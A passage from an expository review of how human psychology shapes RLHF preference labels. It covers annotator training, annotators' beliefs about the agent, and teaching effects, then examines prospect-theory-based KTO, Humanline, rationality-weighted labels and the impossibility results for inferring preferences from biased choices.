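The researchers also repeated the training experiment with a new game for the labelling stage, and repeated the question experiment with tunnels. The last two columns of this table give the share of choices that matched the account the researchers intended.

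| Intervention | Target account | People (treated / control) | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
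| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Changing the question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Without any intervention, people's choices were closer to regret than to partial return in all four experiments that compared the two. This left less room for training to move them towards regret. Showing people the figures and training them in the same game each worked for both regret and partial return.

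Training for regret did not carry over to the new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Participants trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return, but their average difficulty rating was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7. They also rated their own skill at the calculation lower (4.6 against 6.0), so the calculation may simply have been hard to apply to an unfamiliar game. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since untrained people already come close to it.

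The evidence for changing the question is weak. Asking about immediate outcomes raised the match with partial return by 10 percentage points. The researchers found this statistically significant, but their tests treated every label as independent, and nine people supplied all 437 labels in that group. If choices by the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, those labels carry about as much information as 129 independent ones, and a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited for this experiment, mostly for not understanding the game or not paying attention.

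With tunnels, the new wording "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it produced no significant shift towards change in expected return. By the researchers' more sensitive measure, it moved choices towards regret instead. The researchers had chosen the wordings for the main question experiment by voting among themselves, and this result shows the risk of relying on the designers' own sense of what a question means.

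### Clarifying the question or dictating the answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they are trying to change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. A better match with the formula cannot confirm that only this changed, because someone who abandons their own judgment and applies the rule they were taught will match it just as well as someone who now understands the question.

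Participants trained on regret in the original game rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 out of 7 on average, while those trained on partial return rated theirs at 4.2. Both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time. The regret group seems to have learned a precise version of what it already believed. The partial return group was often applying a rule it did not accept, and its training included an instruction not to base choices on which path looked more promising for the future.

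A better test is whether the labels produce an agent that does well by the annotators' own standards. In the game, labels from people trained on regret produced near-optimal agents more often than the control group's labels did. Labels from people trained on partial return did worse than the control group's, even though they fitted the formula far better, so making people agree with the algorithm was not enough to teach it the right goal. The researchers attribute the worse result to the lack of segments that ended early, described above. Results improved when they added 50 artificial pairs in which one segment reached the goal early.

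The researchers assigned the point values, so the participants' own values were not at stake. Annotators judging medical advice or a political essay do have their own values at stake, and there is no assigned score for checking whether training has distorted them. Changing the question seems less intrusive than training, because people asked about decision-making learn what the developer wants to know but remain free to judge which decision was better, whereas feedback on "correct" preferences removes some of that freedom.

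A developer could also use more than one account. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, collecting separate sets of labels for different accounts and learning from both. In the lottery example, one set would record that winning is better than losing, and the other that buying a ticket is a poor decision.

### What the annotator expects the agent to do next

Judging by regret assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the segment ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, using the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but an agent that imitates that driver imperfectly may go over the edge.

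Suppose the short road saves 10 points and a fall costs 200. If the annotator thinks the car has a probability p of falling, the advantage of the short road is

10 − 200p

This is positive only if p is below 5%. An annotator who expects a 1% chance of a fall will choose the cliff road, and one who expects 10% will choose the long road, even though they agree about the value of time and how bad a crash would be.

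Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the best possible future in the regret formula with the one that the annotator expects:

score of a segment = sum over all steps of [Q_belief(s, a) − V_belief(s)]

Here V_belief(s) is the total reward the annotator expects this agent to earn from situation s onwards, and Q_belief(s, a) is the total they expect if it first takes action a. If the annotator believes the agent is perfect, the score is negative regret.

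The researchers argue that annotators should ideally hold the beliefs that lead to the best agent training can produce from the pairs they label. They also prove a limit on the harm from holding the wrong beliefs. In a simplified setting with error-free labels, misjudging the value of one action by δ reduces the value the trained agent achieves by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point could reduce it by up to 10.

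To see how much beliefs matter in practice, they ran a simulation in which an agent crossed a grid with cliffs near its path. The agent acted at random some of the time, and the simulated annotator held a belief about how often this happened. The table gives the agent's average return after training on the annotator's labels.

| Random actions the annotator expected | Agent with 0% random actions | 10% | 30% | 50% |
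|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result for three of the four agents. The agent with 10% random actions instead did twice as well when the annotator assumed it was perfect. For the agent with 30% random actions, an accurate belief beat assuming perfection by so little that the margins of error overlap. The results support the general idea, but a more accurate belief did not always produce a better agent.

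### A video of a crash

The researchers then tested whether real annotators' beliefs affect their labels. They randomly assigned participants to watch a video of a simulated self-driving car behaving well, a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. In one pair, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

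People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each of these groups and ignored ties, the person who had seen the crash would favour more cautious driving about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

It is less clear that the videos worked by changing beliefs about the car's abilities. After the video, participants wrote down which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the answers for safety concerns. Answers from those who had seen the crash scored lower, which Dandekar and colleagues take as evidence of a changed belief about the car. But the crash may have led participants to mention safety simply by putting danger on their minds. A video of a different car crashing could help separate these explanations.

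How the researchers selected their data adds some doubt. They began with 259 people, kept 146 after checks on attention and data quality, and dropped eight at random to leave 46 in each group. They then analysed only the answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The videos could have affected which pairs people felt sure about, so the groups' results may have differed partly because their answers covered different pairs.

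Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about the agent's known limitations, or periodically showing them examples of its current behaviour during training. They warn that the examples must be representative, because a developer could manipulate the labels by choosing examples that hide the agent's failures.

This advice partly conflicts with their theory, in which the ideal annotator judges with the trained agent in mind. Examples from early in training show a much weaker agent, and annotators who see it crash may reject every overtaking manoeuvre, including those it could soon learn to perform safely. Updating the examples as the agent improves would help with later labels, but the early labels would need to be redone or given less weight. The researchers have not yet tested their recommendations in a full training run with human labels.

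### Preferences or lessons

Annotators may also think about what the system will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so turning down an unfair offer costs money. Participants responded to offers from people or from an AI, and the researchers told some of them that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals.

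Participants who thought they were training an AI held out for fair offers more often, even when this cost them money. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Treiman calls the apparent desire to make AI fair "encouraging" but cautions that other people might have different aims. Another report from the university says that each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with payouts of $1 to $6, and that the change in behavior persisted after the researchers told people their decisions no longer trained anything.

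Suppose people accept a stingy offer 80% of the time in normal play but 60% of the time when they think they are teaching an AI. In the choice formula, the gap between the scores for accepting and rejecting falls from 1.4 to 0.4, although the offer is worth as much as before. An algorithm that treats these teaching decisions as ordinary preferences will therefore misjudge how much people want the money.

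In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool ran three more experiments with the game to test whether people change their behaviour intuitively, because of social norms, or deliberately, for personal gain. According to a summary on the website of Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, a fast, intuitive process explained the decisions better. If so, annotators may be teaching the AI without having decided to, and asking them about their strategy might not reveal this.

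These experiments involved bargaining over money, not comparing an assistant's replies, so they don't show how much teaching affects preference labels. Unlike the participants, RLHF annotators nearly always know they are training an AI, so a developer has no labels from unaware annotators to compare theirs with. Some researchers encourage teaching. Dandekar and colleagues presented their task as a way to improve the car so that participants would think about how it might behave later and not just rate the clips.

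Annotators who choose replies to teach the assistant can be more useful to a developer than those who report their personal preferences. For example, an annotator might enjoy a flattering reply but mark it down because an assistant shouldn't flatter people. But the best lesson depends on how the assistant currently behaves. Suppose an annotator thinks the ideal reply to a question is 200 words long, and has to choose between replies of 100 and 250 words. The longer reply is closer to the ideal, but if the annotator has noticed that the assistant usually rambles, they may choose the shorter one to correct it. The reward model then learns that 100 words are better than 250, and continues to reward short replies after the assistant has stopped rambling.

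Developers could separate the two by asking "Which reply would you rather receive?" and "Which reply should the assistant give to people who ask this?" The second question still encourages annotators to judge on behalf of others, but their task is to choose the right reply rather than to correct the assistant's habits. Randomly assigning each annotator one of the questions would show how often the answers differ. If the bargaining results carry over, each annotator should get only one version, because people who have started teaching may keep doing so after the question changes.

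## Prospect theory as a training objective

Psychology can also shape training after the annotators have finished, through the loss function. The best-known example is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and its loss function is based on prospect theory, the account of risky choice they published in 1979 and revised in 1992.

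### Gains, losses and distorted odds

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, as in the disease problem. That point is often what they have now. People are less sensitive to changes further from it, so going from $100 to $200 feels like a smaller step than going from nothing to $100. They are also loss averse, meaning that losing an amount hurts more than gaining it pleases.

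The 1992 version gives a formula for the value of an outcome z, measured from the reference point:

value of a gain = z^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × (−z)^0.88

The exponent and the loss factor are medians from experiments in which people said what guaranteed amount they would accept instead of a gamble. Gaining $100 has a value of about 58, and losing $100 has a value of about −129. Gaining $200 has a value of about 106, less than twice the value of gaining $100. If we ignore how people perceive the odds, someone with these values would risk $100 on a coin toss only if they could win at least about $251.

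People also distort the odds. If p is the true chance of doing at least this well, then

perceived chance = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 there is no distortion, but for most people γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.6, a 1% chance feels like 6% and a 90% chance like 70%. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives an example of how this distortion favours extreme outcomes. A gamble pays $100 with a probability of 20% and $50 with a probability of 60%. Someone who perceives the 20% as 30%, but correctly sees an 80% chance of winning at least $50, gives the $50 prize a probability of 50% instead of 60%.

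### How KTO works

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses single replies instead of pairs. Each training example consists of a prompt, one reply and a label marking the reply as good or bad. Chatbot users can give such a label with one click, without having to read a second reply.

The next step is to find something that can play the part of money. KTO uses the implied reward, which measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of the reply:

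r = log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the model's current replies, which is the same divergence that the drift penalty in RLHF measures. Sampling fresh replies would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a batch with a reply to a different prompt, average r over these mismatched pairs, and use zero if the average is negative. A good reply counts as a gain only if r is above z₀, so a crude change that raises r and z₀ by the same amount leaves the gain unchanged.

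A logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), then converts the distance from the reference point into a value:

value of a good reply = λ_good × σ(τ(r − z₀))

value of a bad reply = λ_bad × σ(τ(z₀ − r))

The two λs weight good and bad labels. The constant τ, which the paper calls β, sets how soon the curve flattens, and in practice it limits drift much as τ does in RLHF. The loss for one label is its λ minus the value.

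Suppose τ is 0.1, z₀ is 2 and r is 12. The probability of the reply has risen about 160,000-fold, which is an average of about 6% per token in a reply of 200 tokens. If the label is "good" and both weights are 1, the value is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.27. If the label is "bad", the loss is 0.73, and training pushes the probability back down.

Only parts of the original theory survive:

| Prospect theory | KTO |
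|---|---|
| Outcomes are amounts of money | Outcomes are changes in a reply's log-probability |
| People judge from a reference point | Kept, with the average change as the reference point |
| Sensitivity diminishes, with an exponent of 0.88 | Kept, but with a logistic curve, because the exponent made training numerically unstable |
| Losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains | Replaced by separate weights for good and bad labels, both 1 by default |
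| People distort probabilities | Dropped, because people don't see the full range of replies a model could give |

### KTO against direct preference optimisation

The first comparisons used models that are now long out of date. Ethayarajh and colleagues split existing preference pairs into single replies, labelled the chosen ones good and the rejected ones bad, and trained models on them with KTO. They compared the results with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the intact pairs. Across seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did about as well as DPO when both followed training on example answers. Without that training, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so on two.

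KTO's largest gain over DPO was in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback scored 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. KTO did worse on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, scoring 31.2 against DPO's 36.5. In a separate test, human judges compared replies from Mistral 7B with the dataset's own replies, making 214 comparisons for each training method. They preferred the model's replies 72.9% of the time after KTO and 62.1% of the time after DPO.

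More recent results are less favourable to KTO. In *Humanline*, which Ethayarajh co-wrote, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model won 17.4% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after KTO and 18.1% after DPO, adjusted for length. When the model generated new replies during training, it won 22.5% after KTO and 25.0% after DPO. DPO also led in the two other set-ups, though most of these gaps are small enough to be chance. The results fit the original paper's prediction that DPO would do better on preference data with little noise and few contradictions, because the replies were scored by a single reward model, which cannot produce cyclic preferences.

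Researchers still choose KTO when they have no pairs. *MR-Align* (2025) adapts it to make reasoning models more factual, and *ToolRec* (2026) uses it to suggest queries in on-device assistants. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) recommends it when bad outputs are noisy, sparse or incompletely paired. However, Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings, and he lists KTO among the alternatives that see little extensive use.

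### What the gain came from

The standard version of KTO has no loss aversion. With equal weights, the logistic curve is symmetric about the reference point, so gains and losses of the same size matter equally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a thumbs-down should change the model more than a thumbs-up, but sets both weights to 1.0 by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good labels as a whole between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of the bad ones. They suspect that producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks, and suggest the opposite weighting for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

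They also tested altered versions on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks:

| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| No reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Curve steep for losses, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Good labels weigh twice as much | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| Bad labels weigh twice as much | 47.0 | 30.5 |
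| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

Doubling the relative weight of bad labels, the setting closest to the human loss factor of 2.25, lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 22 points. The evidence for the reference point is modest. Removing it lowered the GSM8K score by four points, but all the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, as they would be if the test had 200 questions. In that case, each score would have a margin of error of about seven points, which is larger than the drop.

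The shape of the curve mattered more. Giving KTO a DPO-style curve, which stays steep however large the loss, removed most or all of its lead over DPO on both tests. So diminishing sensitivity to losses, which does come from prospect theory, seems to account for much of the gain.

But a flat curve would help even if people had no such psychology. Statisticians have long used flattened losses to limit the influence of outliers, without any psychological theory. Suppose a reply is labeled good, but everything else the model has learned puts it far on the bad side, with τ(r − z₀) at −5. The slope of KTO's curve there is under 3% of its maximum, so the label has little effect. Under the DPO-style curve, the slope is over 99% of its maximum. KTO therefore limits the damage if the label is a mistake, though the model learns too little if the label is right but hard to learn, a risk that Ethayarajh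 and colleagues acknowledge.

UltraFeedback's labels came from an AI model, so the gain on GSM8K cannot depend on matching the value curve of human annotators. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same value function to binary feedback from running code, which also involves no human sense of loss.

Cheaper labels are a separate advantage, which the experiments support only in part. KTO still beat DPO on both tests above when trained on just one reply from each pair, and on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model it did so after the researchers had discarded 90% of the good replies, so it clearly does not need pairs. However, the main experiments used labels derived from comparisons, through a conversion that Ethayarajh and colleagues call naive, rather than real thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The better reply in a pair is not always good, as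 the harmful "harmless" answers in HH-RLHF showed, and someone who rates a single reply lacks the standard that a second reply provides, as with the music dictionaries.

KTO also treats disagreement differently from DPO. If 60% of labels favour reply A over reply B, DPO stops shifting the model towards A once the shift matches the 60:40 split, so a model that strongly favoured B at the start may keep producing B more often. KTO with equal weights keeps pushing towards A. This helps if the other 40% are mistakes, but if they reflect a real difference in taste, the minority loses its influence.

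Ethayarajh and colleagues claim more broadly that DPO and PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF) work partly because they reflect human biases. They prove that both belong to a family they call human-aware losses. A loss in this family must have a reference point and a value that never falls as the reward rises, but it doesn't need to include loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity. Two methods outside the family did worse in their tests, but the difference was significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. These methods also differ from DPO and PPO in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reflecting human biases.

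### Humanline and the perception of probability

*Humanline* restores the probability weighting that KTO left out. Liu and colleagues wanted to explain why online training, in which the model keeps writing new replies for scoring, usually beats offline training on a fixed set of replies. They assume that people misjudge how likely a model is to produce a given reply and give too much weight to extreme replies. Ideally, training data would follow these perceived probabilities. The model's own replies match them more closely than replies from a weaker or stronger model do, which would explain online training's advantage.

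Liu and colleagues connect this idea to clipping, a feature of PPO and its simpler relative GRPO. Both algorithms divide each token's probability under the current model by its probability under an earlier version. Once this ratio leaves a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, the clipped part of the objective no longer changes with it. Liu and colleagues prove that clipping is a special case of "humanline sampling", a rule they derive from the human weighting curve.

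The proof shows that clipping and the human curve belong to the same flexible family of rules, but that does not make clipping a model of human perception. Humanline sampling uses random thresholds to decide which tokens affect training. The human curve corresponds to thresholds from a Beta(γ, 1) distribution, with γ no greater than 1. The proof derives clipping by letting both parameters of the distribution grow without limit, at which point the thresholds are no longer random and γ is far outside the human range.

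As engineering, the method did well. It makes two changes to an existing objective:

- Every few steps, it replaces the reference model with the trained model from just before the latest update.
- It clips each token's probability ratio, to between 0.22 and 4.48 in these experiments, before calculating the loss.

With both changes, offline GRPO's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 15.5% to 25.2%, matching online GRPO's 25.1% in less than a sixth of the time. Offline DPO and KTO also caught up with their online versions. Data quality still mattered. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained with humanline DPO matched one trained online when the training replies came from a smaller Gemma model (67.5% against 66.5%), but not when they came from Llama 3 (56.3%).

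Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. Liu and colleagues justify this by arguing that the standard for judging a model moves as the model improves. That argument concerns the reference point, not probability. Clipping, which they derive from probability weighting, closed the remaining gap.

The method also worked in mathematics, where the rewards depended on correct answers and formatting. A small model trained with humanline GRPO reached 59.3% accuracy, the same as with online training, while generating new solutions 64 times less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter because the reasoning is in language. A simpler explanation is that the two changes make it safer to train on old data, whatever the source of the reward.

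### From money to text

In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues assume that people perceive the probability of a model's replies according to the curve for monetary gambles. They did not measure this, because doing so across so many possible texts would be intractable, and they list the assumption as a limitation. Chicago Booth, the business school at Ethayarajh's university, nevertheless reports the findings as evidence that online training "distorts probabilities just like humans do".

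Even for money, researchers disagree about how general loss aversion is. In 2015 the psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart showed that it depends on the gambles people see. It appeared when the possible gains covered a wider range than the losses, and disappeared or reversed when the ranges changed. In 2018 the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that the evidence does not support a general tendency for losses to outweigh gains, and that inertia explains many of the classic findings. However, a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average loss factor of about 2. Loss aversion seems real on average but sensitive to context, so 2.25 is a poor choice for a fixed constant in training. Standard KTO does not use 2.25, so its results don't depend on loss aversion and aren't evidence for it.

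A more basic problem with the move to text is that annotators never see what KTO counts as a "gain", which is a change in log-probability between two versions of a model. In a betting experiment, the person who judges the outcome also gains or loses the money. A thumbs-down may mean that a reply fell short of what the annotator expected, but KTO's formula does not measure that expectation. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that the value function for gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text, and they leave finding the right one to future work.

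## Estimating preferences from biased choices

KTO's loss function treats all good labels alike and all bad labels alike. Developers can also apply psychology to individual choices. If they know how people tend to go wrong, they can try to use an annotator's choice to estimate what the annotator wanted. The simplest way is to change β, the rationality parameter, which the standard choice formula sets to 1 for every label.

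### Giving each annotator or question its own β

A common refinement, according to Liu, Shi and Sun, gives each annotator a separate β to reflect their reliability or expertise. Nobody knows the true scores, so the same labels have to determine both the scores and the βs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the two together. The problem is nonconvex, so a search can get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

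*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between inferring the true preference for each pair from the annotators' estimated reliabilities and re-estimating those reliabilities from the inferred preferences. It replaces the single β with a three-by-three table for each annotator, which gives the probability of each label (A better, tie, B better) for each possible true preference. Unlike a single β, the table can represent someone who often marks a tie when A is better.

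Reliable annotators can then outvote a majority. Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two who are right 60% of the time pick B. If they err independently and neither answer was the favourite beforehand, the odds that A is better are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4

This gives A an 80% chance of being the better answer, although B got more votes.

The method fails when most annotators make the same mistake. It has only their labels to learn from, so it rates the people who share the mistake as reliable and those who avoid it as unreliable.

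Liu, Shi and Sun point out that a single β per person is also too coarse, because the same annotator may judge recipes well and legal advice badly. Some models therefore let β vary with the type of question, its estimated difficulty or the time an annotator took. But changing β can change which answer the model favours only if β differs between labels on the same question. If three out of four annotators choose the wrong answer, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 for all of them widens the fitted gap in that answer's favour from 1.1 points to 2.2.

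### Finding the biased labels

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) varies β in this way. One of its examples is Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. People read that Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second answer, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

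The researchers give each label to an AI judge, which estimates the chance D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

using the same logistic curve as KTO. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how sharply β drops around it. In the larger of their two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so β is about 0.95 when D is 0.3 and about 0.05 when D is 0.5. In practice the formula works almost like a switch.

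Suppose three annotators choose the feminist bank teller, with D = 0.5, and one chooses the bank teller, with D = 0.3. If g is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one, the total loss is

−log logistic(0.95g) − 3 × log logistic(−0.05g)

This is smallest when g is about 2.5, so the reward model scores the correct answer higher. With β = 1 for all four labels, the best fit instead scores the other answer higher, by 1.1. When the two scores start out equal, each label shifts them in proportion to its β, so the correct label has about six times the effect of the other three combined.

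The same mechanism magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge had swapped the two values of D, the gap would be about 4.9 in favour of the wrong answer, much worse than with no correction.

For the larger experiment, Horter and colleagues used CogBias, a set of about 29,000 test questions covering 29 cognitive biases. They reduced each question to a biased and an unbiased option and simulated annotators who mostly picked the biased one. They trained a reward model on the simulated choices, then used it to train Mistral 7B, a small language model. The table shows how often the trained model chose the unbiased option.

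| Unbiased to biased labels | β = 1 for every label | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The untrained model scored 42.4%, so with the adjusted β it improved even when most of its labels were wrong. But guessing between two options would score 50%, which makes the result at one to five look less impressive. Other fixed values of β did no better than 1, as expected from the formula, because they only rescale the scores. The method also raised the score of a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%. Mistral's score on a general test of truthfulness did not change significantly.

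A smaller experiment used BRU, a dataset of 205 questions on eight biases. When biased labels outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, the trained model scored 49.2%, compared with about 10% when trained with a fixed β. It did not significantly beat the untrained model, but the test had only 21 questions. Horter and colleagues also used this dataset to try a β that depended on whether a question was likely to elicit bias, but not on which answer the annotator chose. The score fell to 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β. This β gave all labels on a question the same weight, so the model still learned the majority's biased answers.

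### How much the judge contributes

The average of 67.6% combines very different results. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the correction raised the score by over 80 percentage points. For the four biases on which the judge performed close to chance, the gain was at most one point. Even these poor judgments did not make the model worse, which Horter and colleagues find reassuring, but the baseline averaged 1.8%, so the score had little room to fall.

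They also added random noise to the judge's estimates to test how much error the method tolerates. They calculated that the resulting βs still helped more than they harmed, even when the judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. This is weaker evidence than the main results because they did not train models on the noisy estimates.

The judge's estimates for CogBias also relied on labeled data. The researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the types on which the estimates were consistently backwards, and reversed those estimates. They chose the values of k and θ that best separated biased from unbiased answers. Ordinary preference data has no labels showing which bias, if any, might affect each comparison.

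Because the labels were simulated, the results are weak evidence that the method recovers human preferences. In the main experiment, every question had one unbiased label and three biased ones, so almost everything the model learned about which answer was right came from the judge. The judge identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time on held-out CogBias questions. A developer with such a judge could train on its judgments and ignore the annotators, but Horter and colleagues do not compare their method with this simpler option. The experiment shows that β can transfer information from a judge to a reward model, but its ability to also preserve information that only real annotators have is still untested.

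Even a perfect judge would only identify labels to ignore. With β between 0 and 1, the choice formula always gives the higher-scoring answer at least a 50% chance, so it cannot describe people who pick the worse answer three times out of four. Recovering information from their mistakes would require a model of how they arise.

### One choice, three explanations

Without an answer key, it is much harder to tell a mistake from an unusual preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can never separate the two. Consider an annotator who always picks friendly replies over precise ones. At least three explanations fit:

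| Explanation | What the annotator wants | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Friendly replies | Picks what they want |
| Anti-rational | Precise replies | Picks the opposite of what they want |
| Indifferent | Neither in particular | Picks friendly replies regardless of what they want |

The second explanation sounds absurd, but it predicts exactly the same choices as the first. The choice formula has the same ambiguity, because reversing the signs of both β and the scores changes nothing:

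β(r_A − r_B) = (−β)(r_B − r_A)

Developers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive. This is a reasonable assumption about people, but developers don't learn it from the labels.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents their goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and contains all their biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Observing more behaviour therefore does not help identify the person's reward function, even if we know what they would do in every situation. Whatever an assistant does on the person's behalf, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

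When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and found that choosing the simplest explanation does not help either. Any explanation must reproduce the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than a bare description of that behaviour. The three explanations in the table are almost as simple as such a description. The rational one, for instance, adds only a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

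A realistic explanation needs more detail. To explain the experiment in which students' social security numbers influenced the prices they offered, it would have to specify how strong the anchor was and why it affected some products more than others. The researchers argue that this detail makes realistic explanations more complex than the absurd ones, but they have not proved it. They did prove that reversing both the goals and the planner of any realistic explanation produces another explanation of about the same complexity. These proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, since a contrived language could make any explanation look simple.

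People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way to pursue it. Preference learning is still possible under their result, but developers have to supply some assumptions of their own. For their method, Horter and colleagues assume that the answers psychologists classify as biased are errors.

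Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help us infer what they want. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in the game against Bob, who is playing confidently. She may want his money and expect her cards to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. Staying in fits both goals, but we could tell them apart if we knew whether she based her decision on her cards or on Bob's behaviour.

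### Learning biases from behaviour

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They illustrate the risk of assuming the wrong bias with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through the night and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a system that expects people to chase short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

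The researchers simulated people walking through grids with good and bad squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. The researchers also made versions of each that sometimes chose worse moves at random. They trained a neural network to imitate how these simulated people planned, inferred their goals, and measured how much of the maximum reward an agent with those inferred goals could earn. These are the averages across all the simulated people:

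| How the network modelled planning | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Assumed random errors only | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Learned without any starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the version with no starting point predicted 72.4% of their moves in new grids, more than any other version, but learned almost nothing about their goals. A developer who judged a reward model only by how well it predicts choices could similarly fail to notice that it had learned little about what people want.

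Shah and colleagues concluded that using a neural network as the planner lost more reward than learning biases gained. For a perfect planner, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network that had learned from known goals recovered 86.9%. The results in their appendix are more favourable to learning. The exact calculation assumed perfect planning, and when the simulated people also made random errors, it recovered an average of only 48%, while the same network recovered 92%. An exact calculation that allowed for random errors might have done better than both, but the researchers did not test one.

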